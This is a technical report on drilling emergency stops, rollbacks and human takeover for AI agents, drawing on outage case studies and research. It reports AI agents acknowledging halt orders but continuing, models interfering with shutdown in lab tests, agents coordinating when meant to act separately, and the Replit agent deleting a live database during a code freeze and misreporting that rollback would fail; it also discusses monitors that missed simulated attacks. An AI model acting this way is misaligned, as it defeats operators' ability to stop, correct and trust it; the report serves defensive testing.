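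Staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect the router from the market, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg as well. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

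The rollback restored the old software, but new-style orders kept arriving. Any system has this weakness if engineers can restore its code without also restoring the data, messages or settings it receives. Google Cloud advises practising a rollback while a release is running well, but that would have exposed the fault only if the test orders carried the flag. A red team would therefore roll back one server at a time in the replica while sending it new-style orders, and compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight did not make that comparison on its live router. The team could also deliberately leave one server out of an update to see whether anybody notices.

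The more useful lesson for the operator may be about which intervention to choose. A rollback requires a correct diagnosis, but disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. It would also have left some customers' orders unfilled, but that harm was small compared with losing $10 million a minute. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

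### Wrong scope and false success

A command can take effect quickly and still act on the wrong targets. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare began running an automatic task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task was supposed to query a database for the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the name of the filter for those blocks without a value. The database software treated the blank as no filter and returned every block, and the task began to delete them all.

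The task withdrew about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before an engineer shut it down 50 minutes later. Shutting it down stopped the deletions but did not reverse them. Some customers could reconnect their own addresses from the dashboard. Others had also lost the settings that tied their addresses to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings back to every machine on the network. The last of these customers recovered more than four hours after the task had stopped.

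Cloudflare had a staging environment with data that matched the live system as closely as possible, and it had tested the feature. But the testers had followed the steps a customer would take, and no test had the automatic task make changes on its own. The mock data was also inadequate. A better test would fill the replica with some blocks marked for deletion and many that are not, run the task itself and count what remains. The same approach works for a stop command. If an operator leaves the "which workers?" field empty, the console might halt every worker or none, and either could be disastrous at the wrong time. The safest design rejects an empty field and shows the operator a list of targets before acting.

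Tuber and Trumic also describe a planned circuit breaker, which would automatically stop changes that are too fast or too broad. It would need its own tests, including some with large but legitimate changes.

A false report of success can be harder to spot than a wrong target. In the November 2025 outage that Prince described, a database query produced a new settings file every five minutes. At first the file was faulty only when the query ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. The team initially suspected an attack. An operator who pressed a stop button just before a good file arrived would have seen the errors disappear and concluded that the button had worked.

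To test for this, the red team can inject a fault that comes and goes. If half the files are good at random, four clean five-minute periods in a row will occur by chance one time in 16. A ten-minute check was long enough for the worker in the refund drill, but it would be far too short here.

The wording of messages matters too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the faulty server, which described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did might have thought Power Peg was safely off. A red team can show such messages to night-shift staff who don't know about the fault and ask what they would do next.

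### Emergency accounts and approval

Break-glass access is supposed to help staff who cannot reach their own tools. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), defines it as a procedure that lets certain people raise their level of access for urgent work. Cloudflare acknowledges in the plan that security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both the November and December outages. That helps to explain why the December reversal started more than 20 minutes after the company declared an incident, though it took only about a minute to spread.

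Customers had the same trouble in November because the dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. Customers who had already logged in or whose programs held a separate access key could still make changes, but most others could not get in. A retailer that plans to stop its agent through a supplier's website should find out whether it has another way to reach the controls.

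Emergency accounts can fail in less obvious ways. The only person who knows the password may have left, or the security code may go to a phone that nobody has charged for a year. A certificate may have expired. An account that works may still give too much access, so that a tired operator who only needs to pause refunds could delete the customer database.

A red team should try each account from a clean laptop with the normal login service switched off, and check which actions the account can perform and which are blocked. A replica can show that the procedure works and that the permissions are right, but it has its own copies of the accounts, which may be valid when the real ones have expired. Someone therefore has to sign in to the live console periodically with the real emergency account and run a harmless command.

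Organisations also have to decide how many people must approve a stop. Suppose three people hold emergency accounts. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable within five minutes, and an intruder has a 1% chance of stealing each account in a given year. If these chances are independent, the choices compare as follows.

| Who must approve | Chance that staff cannot stop the system in time | Chance per year that an intruder can stop it |
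|---|---|---|
| One named person | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 3% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring approval from two people instead of any one makes misuse about a hundred times less likely, but makes a failed stop 28 times more likely. In practice, these chances are not independent. If 2% of incidents also cut off everybody's phones, as the Rogers outage did, the chance of a failed stop rises to about 2.1% with one approver and 4.7% with two. The second approver then only roughly doubles the risk, and the retailer would gain more from buying phones on another network than from changing the approval rule. A single deceptive email that fools two account holders would also make two-person approval much weaker than it appears in the table.

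### Easy to use or hard to misuse

The stop button is an attractive target because it gives an intruder a ready-made way to shut the service down. An intruder who is using the agent to steal might instead disable the button, or change what the console displays so that staff believe they have stopped the theft. Emergency accounts also attract attackers because they often bypass the usual checks. The same concern applies to tools that guard other tools. After the Facebook outage, Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM it was alarming that one audit tool could be a single point of failure.

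Staff may not know at first whether they face an attacker or an accident. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack in November 2025, and Rogers's technology chief warned his counterparts at rival firms about possible cyberattacks an hour after the Rogers network failed. If the security team responds by locking accounts, it may lock out the people trying to fix the fault. A red team could include an ambiguous scenario in which the security staff and the operators each follow their own procedure, to see whether the procedures conflict.

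Facebook accepted that its security measures had slowed the recovery but still thought them worthwhile, because they protect the company every day and such an outage should be rare. That reasoning is sound if such outages are rare and the company can tolerate a few extra hours of recovery. It would be weaker for Knight, where every minute was so expensive. After two outages within three weeks, Cloudflare instead decided to give more people emergency access.

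An organisation can protect different actions to different degrees. One operator should be able to pause the refund agent from a prominent button, while revoking all of the retailer's payment keys or restarting the agent after a suspected break-in might require a second person. The pause account should not be able to edit refunds or grant access, so that anyone who steals it could cause little more than a nuisance. Alerting the whole team whenever somebody uses an emergency account costs almost nothing and delays nobody.

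Speed involves a similar compromise. A stop command that reaches every server in seconds is ideal if it works, but that speed is also why Cloudflare's faulty one broke so many websites at once. Sending the command to a few servers first would limit the damage from a bad stop, but the others would keep misbehaving while engineers waited for the result. In *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, Gergely Orosz adds that gradual rollouts slow down every change and make little sense for smaller companies. It is reasonable to keep the instant route for stop commands but allow only a few simple actions on it, and test each of them against every kind of target.

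### Cloudflare's repairs and drills

Cloudflare called its repair programme "Code Orange: Fail Small" and put it ahead of all other work. The December 2025 plan had three parts: gradual rollouts of settings changes, better behaviour when a component fails, and emergency access that does not depend on the broken systems. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete. One of the programme's tasks, replacing a risky manual job with an automated one, caused the February outage.

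For the rollouts, Cloudflare's engineers built Snapstone, which bundles a settings change into a package, releases it in stages and reverses it automatically if the network's health declines. Teams can use it for a data file like the one behind the November outage or a control flag like the one behind December's. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal settings changes no longer reach the network instantly. It does not explain whether an emergency kill switch can still reach the network quickly, which is what an operator facing a runaway system would most want to know.

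Cloudflare also changed its components so that one receiving settings it cannot read now keeps the last working version, if it has one. Otherwise, the component either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it, depending on which the team has judged less harmful for that product. For some services, Cloudflare runs separate copies for different groups of customers and updates the copy for free customers first. A bad change should then affect only a small share of free customers before the system reverses it.

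The work on emergency access began with an audit of the tools staff need to see what is happening, find a fault and change the live system. Besides the backup authorisation, engineers wrote emergency scripts and set up alternative network routes. Small teams tried these out before the 200-person drill in April 2026, so a broken script would hold up a few engineers instead of the whole department. A separate communications team practised sending customers clear and regular updates, because Cloudflare had found that what engineers observed during an incident did not always reach customers in a usable form.

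Cloudflare says that the completed work would have prevented the November and December outages. This is plausible for the specific faults, since a staged release would probably have caught both before they spread. The drill is harder to assess. Cloudflare says it gave engineers practice in using the emergency routes under pressure, but does not report the timings, how many participants got in, what counted as a pass or which faults the exercise uncovered. It also does not say whether the organisers switched off the normal login system. If they left it on, the drill would not have exposed an emergency script that depended on it. Cloudflare adds that automation keeps the routes working between drills, but gives no figures for how often they have failed.

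## Confirming that an AI agent has stopped

A console may show that an AI agent has stopped when only one part of the agent has halted. The agent can halt on command while something it started earlier keeps running.

### The parts of an agent

The refund agent has a model, a harness, tools such as the program that sends refunds, and credentials that those tools use to log in. It may also keep notes in memory, queue or schedule jobs, and start sub-agents, which are other agents that each do part of the task. Stopping one of these parts can leave the others running.

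| If staff halt only | What may continue |
|---|---|
| The model | Tools that are already running, and queued or scheduled jobs |
| The harness | Programs it has launched, sub-agents on other machines, and requests that other services have accepted |
| The credentials | The agent itself, and any service that still accepts a cached permission |
| The queue | Jobs that workers have already picked up, and new jobs from the scheduler |
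| The sub-agents | The main agent, which can start new ones |
| Everything except memory | Nothing at first, but saved instructions may start the fault again after a restart |

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a small test in which developers interrupted their own harness during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect.

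Popular frameworks have similar faults. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks (ready-made software for building a harness). Khan wrote small programs with no AI model, cancelled each one while a tool was working, and logged when the tool's action took effect. In every framework, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the cancellation had apparently succeeded. Three frameworks stopped cleanly if the programmer had written the tool so that Python could interrupt it, but not if the same tool ran on a separate thread, a difference that an operator at a console can't see.

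Some of this behaviour is deliberate. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a cancel request, but *Airlock* quotes its rule that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Microsoft's Semantic Kernel can cancel a group of agents, but agents that have already received messages continue. In most of these frameworks, a cancel command only requests a stop, and killing the process is the only way to force the work to end.

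*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into AI systems, calls for the revocation of a credential to also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Otherwise staff could cancel the refund agent's key while one of its sub-agents kept a working copy.

### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

Asking an agent whether it has stopped is the simplest check, but the model has only the information that the harness passes to it. In the test above, a model that repeated the message "aborted before completion" would have accurately relayed what it was told, but the message was false.

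Agents can also acknowledge a stop order without following it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a routine check of a server's disk, memory and workload. After the first or second command, the experimenter sent a notice to halt. The agent didn't stop in any of the 40 runs. In 20 runs, the notice arrived as a message in the conversation. Every agent acknowledged it but still ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. In the other 20, the notice came at the end of a command's output, and no agent mentioned it.

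Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently, stopping in 16 of 20 runs with the same server and the notice in the command output. In another test, of six models on a simulated task, Gemini stopped every time. Each of the other five, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most five of 20 runs. Across all six models, the agents stopped on request in 28 of 120 runs.

Munirathinam then changed the harness to end the agent's loop of actions as soon as the notice appeared, without giving the model another turn. This worked in all 120 runs. The design guaranteed this result, as the paper acknowledges, so the test mainly confirms that the code ran properly with six different models. It doesn't cover anything running outside that loop.

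In some laboratory tests, AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop has to work whether or not the agent cooperates. Perez argues that it must use controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around, and TechTarget similarly recommends keeping the kill switch outside the model's reasoning and prompts. TechTarget also claims that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so. Gemini's results contradict that, since the stop worked in 16 of 20 runs, but few operators would accept that success rate for an emergency stop.

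### A stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire recommends stand-down drills to check that agents have stopped, and argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop. A replica makes this possible by letting the agent work with dummy services first.

The test task has to involve every part of the system that the stop is supposed to reach. Engineers might give the refund agent a backlog of 200 complaints, some with photographs for a sub-agent to examine and some that require a reminder to the customer the next morning. They first let the agent finish and record its actions in each connected service. Suppose it issues 90 refunds and sends 15 reminders after the fifth minute. If engineers then repeat the task, stop the agent at five minutes, and find no later refunds or reminders, the stop has had an effect. The drill can't test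 the stop if the agent would have finished within five minutes anyway.

In the next run, an engineer orders the agent to stop midway through. *Safe AI Evaluation* describes a shutdown controller that uses its records to find related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Engineers can then make the following checks with tools and logs that the agent can't change.

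| What to confirm | How to check | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Processes have ended | Compare the programs running on every machine before and after the stop | A program that the agent started on a machine outside the list |
| Services refuse the credentials | Make a harmless request with each key from a separate machine, before and after the stop | A network fault that looks like a refusal |
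| Queues and schedules are empty | Count jobs in the main queue, the retry queue and the scheduler | A queue that emptied because another worker did the jobs |
| Sub-agents are gone | Match each sub-agent's recorded start with a recorded end | A sub-agent missing from the log |
| No further action appears | Read the payment ledger, mail server and order database directly | A check that finishes before the next scheduled job |

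The last check has to continue past the longest delay in the system. If the agent has scheduled reminders for nine the next morning, an hour without activity in the afternoon doesn't show that the reminders are gone. Engineers can move the replica's clock forward instead of waiting overnight.

A drill can pass just because the model complies. If Gemini stops when asked, nobody learns whether the enforced stop would have worked, and a model that recognises the drill as a test may comply more readily than usual. Engineers can test the enforced stop by replacing the model with a short script that ignores every message and keeps requesting refunds. Khan's test programs show that engineers can check stop controls without an AI model. The drill with the real model is still useful, because the model may start sub-agents or save notes in ways nobody planned, which a script won't do.

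### Many agents at once

A stop that is very reliable for one agent can be unreliable for a large group. If each agent stops 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 refund workers stop is 98%. For 1,000 agents, it is 37%. The engineers therefore need to count the agents still running, because a spot check of ten of the 1,000 would almost certainly miss a single agent that had not stopped.

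Agents can also keep each other's work going. To recover from crashes, many queue systems automatically give a dead worker's unfinished job to another worker, which is unwelcome when the first worker was stopped deliberately. Homeland Security Newswire recommends that organisations drill agents as a team, citing OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents that were supposed to work separately communicated and acted together. In a team drill, engineers might first stop one agent while others hold its messages, to see whether any of them takes over the task or restarts it, and then stop the whole group.

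### During a write operation

The most awkward moment to stop an agent is after it has sent a refund order and before the provider has confirmed it. The refund may have gone through, but neither the agent nor the console has a record of whether it did. If each of the 20 workers spends 2% of its time in this state, a stop at a random moment will catch at least one of them in it about a third of the time, so a drill could easily miss the problem. It is more efficient to have the dummy provider delay its confirmation for a minute and order the stop during the delay.

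Pauses need a similar test. Khan found that in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause held back only the action awaiting approval. If the agent had started another action in the same step, that one went ahead. For example, the agent might email a customer to say that a refund is on its way while a manager is still deciding whether to approve it.

An action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, which used four AI models and three tasks chosen to provoke this fault. It happened every time a model requested the two actions together. On customer-service tasks that Khan had not written, the models mostly acted one step at a time, so the fault may be uncommon in daily use. When Khan sent the actions through a separate program that held each one until a person had decided, no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. This protection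 works only if every action passes through the program.

Resuming an agent can also cause problems. In the LangGraph framework, an agent that resumed after a pause restarted the interrupted step, repeating any action it had already taken. If the refund agent sends the money and then pauses for approval to close the complaint, it could pay the customer twice when it resumes. The drill should continue until the agent is working again and the engineers have checked the ledger for duplicate payments.

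### With the control channel down

In another run, engineers cut the connection between the console and the agent but leave the agent connected to the payment provider. TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its controls. Engineers can build this by having the harness renew its permission to act every minute. A worker that can't renew it will stop within a minute, apart from any action already in progress. At 12 wrong refunds a minute, the retailer would lose up to about £480 after the connection fails.

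This arrangement also halts healthy agents whenever the control network fails. The engineers should test that case and confirm that the workers resume without repeating jobs. A retailer can probably tolerate a short interruption to refunds, but halting an agent that is adjusting a physical process may be unsafe.

### Stopping and undoing

Once the refund agent has stopped, staff have to check with the provider whether each payment it sent is pending, complete or still possible to cancel. They need their own credentials for this, because they have just revoked the agent's.

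*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent doing the repair must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. A completed refund usually fails these conditions because the customer has the money and may have spent it. A deleted database can meet them if there is a complete backup and nobody has acted on the loss.

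The authors also sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These are draft judgements made with AI assistance. When one author reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more cautious. The 57% figure is therefore rough, but it is a reason for a retailer to list the irreversible actions before a drill.

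Engineers can use a replica to rehearse restoring a deleted database. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the database held thousands of entries. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

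The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He believed this at first but then found that "the rollback did work", according to his posts, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually. In both accounts, the data came back and the agent was wrong. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* adds that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

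Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and apparently nothing outside the agent enforced it. Replit later addressed both problems. Fortune lists automatic separation of the development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking the live code.

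Replit's documentation warned that a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that a second person edited after the agent. Restoring the saved copy erased the second person's work. A method that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a drill, a colleague should therefore add a few genuine orders to the replica after the agent's mistake and before the rollback. The engineers can then check that the rollback removed the mistake and kept the orders.

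Undoing several agents' work is even harder. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, when agents' actions interleave, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. For example, if one agent refunds an order and another then closes the account, staff may have to reopen the account before they can correct the refund.

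### Benchmarks of interruption and recovery

Researchers have built many mechanisms for undoing agents' work but have seldom measured how well they perform. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found no shared benchmark for comparing them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes one reason. An existing benchmark could not test ways of reversing an agent's side effects because its tasks only involved looking up information.

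The benchmark *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) fills part of this gap. It ran each task twice from the same starting conditions. One run was normal, and in the other a service completed an action but its confirmation never reached the agent. The main study used 12 tasks and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The agents completed 2,406 of the 2,880 normal runs (84%). In the runs that matched those 2,406 but lost the confirmation, they recovered in 1,124 (47%). Simply trying again created a duplicate, such as a second charge, in 53% of all trials. Larger commercial models showed a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from the fault.

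One remedy is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the service recognise and ignore repeats. On the two payment tasks where the service supported these keys, the agents recovered every time with no duplicates. But only three of the 12 tasks used a service that supported them, and across all 12 the improvement over simple retries was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 24). Before relying on these keys, a retailer should send the same refund request twice to its payment provider's test service and check that it pays only once.

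Other benchmarks interrupt the agent with a new instruction. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks on replicas of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. A message, usually sent after 60% of the expected steps, added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. After an added requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the final goal within 30 further actions in about 55% of tasks, and Mistral Large 3 did so in about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions. The comparison runs never received the extra requirement, so these figures partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

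*IHBench* (2026) tests voice agents in ten business areas, such as customer service and healthcare scheduling. It interrupts them mid-sentence in six ways and checks whether they return to the correct step. As conversations grew longer, proprietary models lost performance about 3.3 times more slowly than openly available ones. Like the web benchmark, *IHBench* measures how well an agent copes with a change in the conversation, so even perfect scores on both would not show that the agent's stop button works.

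### What developers and vendors say they do

OpenAI requires its staff to pause flagged activity unless they conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule covers the company's own research, not its customers' agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the 30 minutes begin. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the teams would pause the training run or evaluation.

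The rule makes pausing the default, so the teams don't have to prove that something is wrong before they act. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting the activity, and the rule allows another 30, so an hour could pass before the teams pause anything. At the refund agent's rate of 12 wrong refunds a minute, that hour would cost £28,800. That delay may suit a research run that staff have already isolated from the internet, but it is too long for an agent that pays out money.

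OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools during evaluations or training by trial and error. For the more capable Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The announcement doesn't include results from drills or how long a pause takes to reach every process.

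Axios reports that, in results Anthropic published, the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. The research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. This outside test did not examine whether staff could stop an agent after an alert.

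Commercial products concentrate on cutting off access. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. It offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop. For the refund agent, a soft stop would avoid leaving payments half-finished but might complete the wrong ones. MuleSoft says its own control software enforces the stop, so a misbehaving agent can't ignore it.

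Axios repeats the company's claim that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but mentions no outside test. Khan's study doesn't provide one, because it covered only software that a researcher could run and inspect locally, which excludes closed commercial services.

A customer can test such a product in its own replica. MuleSoft's documentation tells administrators to identify agents the same way in the detection and kill switch settings, so that the product blocks the agent it has flagged. Engineers could run two test agents, trigger an alert for one and check that only that one loses access. They should then try the blocked agent's keys directly with the payment provider, in case the agent can bypass MuleSoft's software.

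## Testing whether people can intervene in time

A script can check that a stop command works, but not whether the operator on duty will use it. The operator has to notice the fault, understand it, be willing to halt the agent, and remember how to run the service without it. Pilots, nuclear operators and drivers of automated cars face similar demands, and researchers have tested all three groups in simulators. There is much less evidence about people who supervise AI agents, so this section relies mostly on studies of older kinds of automation.

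### What to measure

The nuclear industry has some of the most detailed rules for testing people and equipment together. NUREG-0711, 2012 guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a company should validate a new control room. A crew works through scenarios on a simulator and has to complete specified tasks within set time and performance limits. The testers also check whether the crew understands what the plant is doing, and whether the workload keeps people alert without overburdening them.

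The guidance sets criteria and doesn't report how well crews perform, but its details are useful to anyone planning a drill. The simulator should reproduce the noise and lighting of the real room and include controls the scenario doesn't need, because neighbouring controls can affect how people use the ones they need. If a task takes someone into a radioactive area, the measured time should include putting on protective clothing. The tests should cover the smallest permitted crew and the handover between shifts. Nobody who helped design the control room may belong to the team that validates it.

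The NRC also wants companies to test the assumptions in their risk calculations. A company may assume that operators will diagnose a fault and take a particular action, and it can use the simulator to check whether real crews do so. A retailer makes a similar assumption when it writes "the on-call operator will halt the agent" in an emergency plan.

Different people may fail at different points, so it helps to measure four abilities separately.

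| Ability | What to measure | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the first wrong action until someone notices | Nobody notices within the time allowed |
| Diagnosis | Share of participants who identify the fault or choose an action that works whatever the cause | A confident response to the wrong fault |
| Decision | Time from recognising the fault to ordering a halt | Waiting too long, or halting a healthy agent |
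| Manual control | Time until people are running the service within its limits, and their error rate afterwards | A fast takeover that causes new harm |

### Detection

When an automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle, the driver has to take back control, often after an alarm. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from the alarm, or from the hazard if there was no alarm, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds across 520 average times from different experimental conditions.

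That time includes noticing, deciding and moving, but comparisons within the same studies show what helps people notice. Drivers who got an alarm responded 0.58 seconds faster than drivers who didn't. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alarms that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although five or fewer studies support each of those comparisons. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger benefit from alarms, a 64.7% reduction, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

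A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for the refund agent, but the type of alarm does. An operator reading complaints on another screen may miss a purely visual alarm, such as a number turning red on a dashboard, but is less likely to miss a phone call.

Average times can hide the people who never respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that the driving studies left such drivers out of their averages, which makes the published times too short. Suppose ten operators take part in 30-minute refund drills, and nine notice the fault after four minutes on average while the tenth never notices. The average is four minutes without the tenth operator and at least 6.6 minutes with them. It is more informative than either average to report that one operator in ten missed a fault that cost £14,400 in half an hour, at the £480 a minute used in the earlier drill.

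### Diagnosis

A person can notice a fault and still misread it. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a realistic flight simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practised. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

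The summary gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much worse the pilots did, and 18 people is a small group. But the comparison is strong because the pilots already knew the correct responses. Geven's explanation is that standard drills don't let pilots practise recognising the many forms an emergency can take.

Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX show how a simulator can make diagnosis too easy. Two of these airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic function, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the tail stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined what Boeing had assumed pilots would do if MCAS activated by mistake.

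According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure that includes using two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US aviation regulator. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw a control wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier.

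The tests did not simulate the faulty sensor, so they also left out all the other warnings it would set off. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared because the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Each warning directed the pilots to a different checklist.

The pilots' responses on three flights varied and did not match Boeing's assumptions. The first flight landed safely. Its crew countered several of MCAS's nose-down movements before the captain used the cut-off switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again and used manual trim for the rest of the flight. On the aircraft's next flight, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots correctly countered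 it each time until the last few, but this did not stop MCAS from activating again.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The NTSB chairman said the report addresses this gap and does not analyse the pilots' actions, so it is not proof that the extra alerts alone caused the crashes. The report does show that the simulator tests could not have revealed whether those alerts would confuse a crew.

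The refund drill has the same weakness, because the organisers start the fault by changing a single rule. In real life, the cause might be a failure of the returns database. Warehouse staff would then report missing parcels, customers would complain about wrong order histories, and the finance system might raise an alert. To test diagnosis, the organisers should break the database in the replica and let the alarms follow.

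Observers can record the first explanation anyone gives aloud and the first action the team takes. It's better not to ask participants during the drill what they think is wrong, because asking reveals that something is wrong. A team also needs to diagnose less if it has an intervention that works for many causes. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their order router without knowing why it was misbehaving.

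### Decision

People who understand a fault may still wait before acting. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to respond when they had more time available. The researchers attribute this to the difference between how fast people can respond and how fast they feel they need to. Drivers with time to spare may sensibly check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. With the refund agent, however, every minute of checking costs money, and an operator who knows the limit is ten minutes may be tempted to use most of them.

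Operators also have personal reasons to wait. Halting a healthy agent during the January sales is a visible mistake attributable to one person, while losses from a late halt are easier to blame on the agent. A rule like OpenAI's, which makes pausing the default, should reduce the pressure to wait.

A drill can test whether operators are willing to intervene, as well as how fast they do it. Someone could play a sales manager who rings the operator and insists that the agent keep running. The NRC asks testers to script what outside personnel will say, so that different crews face the same situation. The operator passes by halting a faulty agent despite the call or, in a run without a fault, by leaving the agent alone even if the caller is alarmed.

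### Manual control

The fastest takeover isn't always the best. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, and they note that in several studies, drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering too hard. Similarly, an operator might halt the refund agent within seconds but then approve the entire backlog just to clear it.

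People who take over from automation have to start from whatever state it has left the system in. The pilots of the second 737 MAX to crash apparently used the switches that cut off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was still out of balance with its nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the stabiliser responded to the electric controls again, which suggests that the motor was no longer cut off. The automated system, MCAS, then pushed the nose down once more.

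A manual-control drill should start with errors already in the system. If staff begin with an empty queue, they only show that they can issue refunds by hand. After a real fault, they would face half-finished complaints, customers who have been paid twice and others who have not been paid at all. The organisers can run the faulty agent in the replica for 15 minutes, stop it, and then ask staff to take over. They can then measure how long the service takes to meet its normal standards and what share of cases staff get wrong over the next few hours.

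### Why drills flatter

Participants usually know that a drill is coming. In the driving studies, people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the alarm, although Zhang and colleagues had only a few studies for this comparison. The evidence for practice is stronger. Drivers were a full second faster the second time they took over than the first, a difference of more than a third of the overall average takeover time. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so practice may have shortened that average too.

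Drills also have the advantage of rested participants. In a handful of studies, drivers who had their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to respond than alert drivers with nothing else to do. Someone responding to an incident at four in the morning might be in that condition, unlike the volunteers in a drill at ten in the morning.

The pilots in the 747 simulator show how much it helps to know the scenario. An organisation that repeats the same refund surge every quarter will probably see its times improve, but it can't tell from those results whether staff have become better at handling faults in general or only that one.

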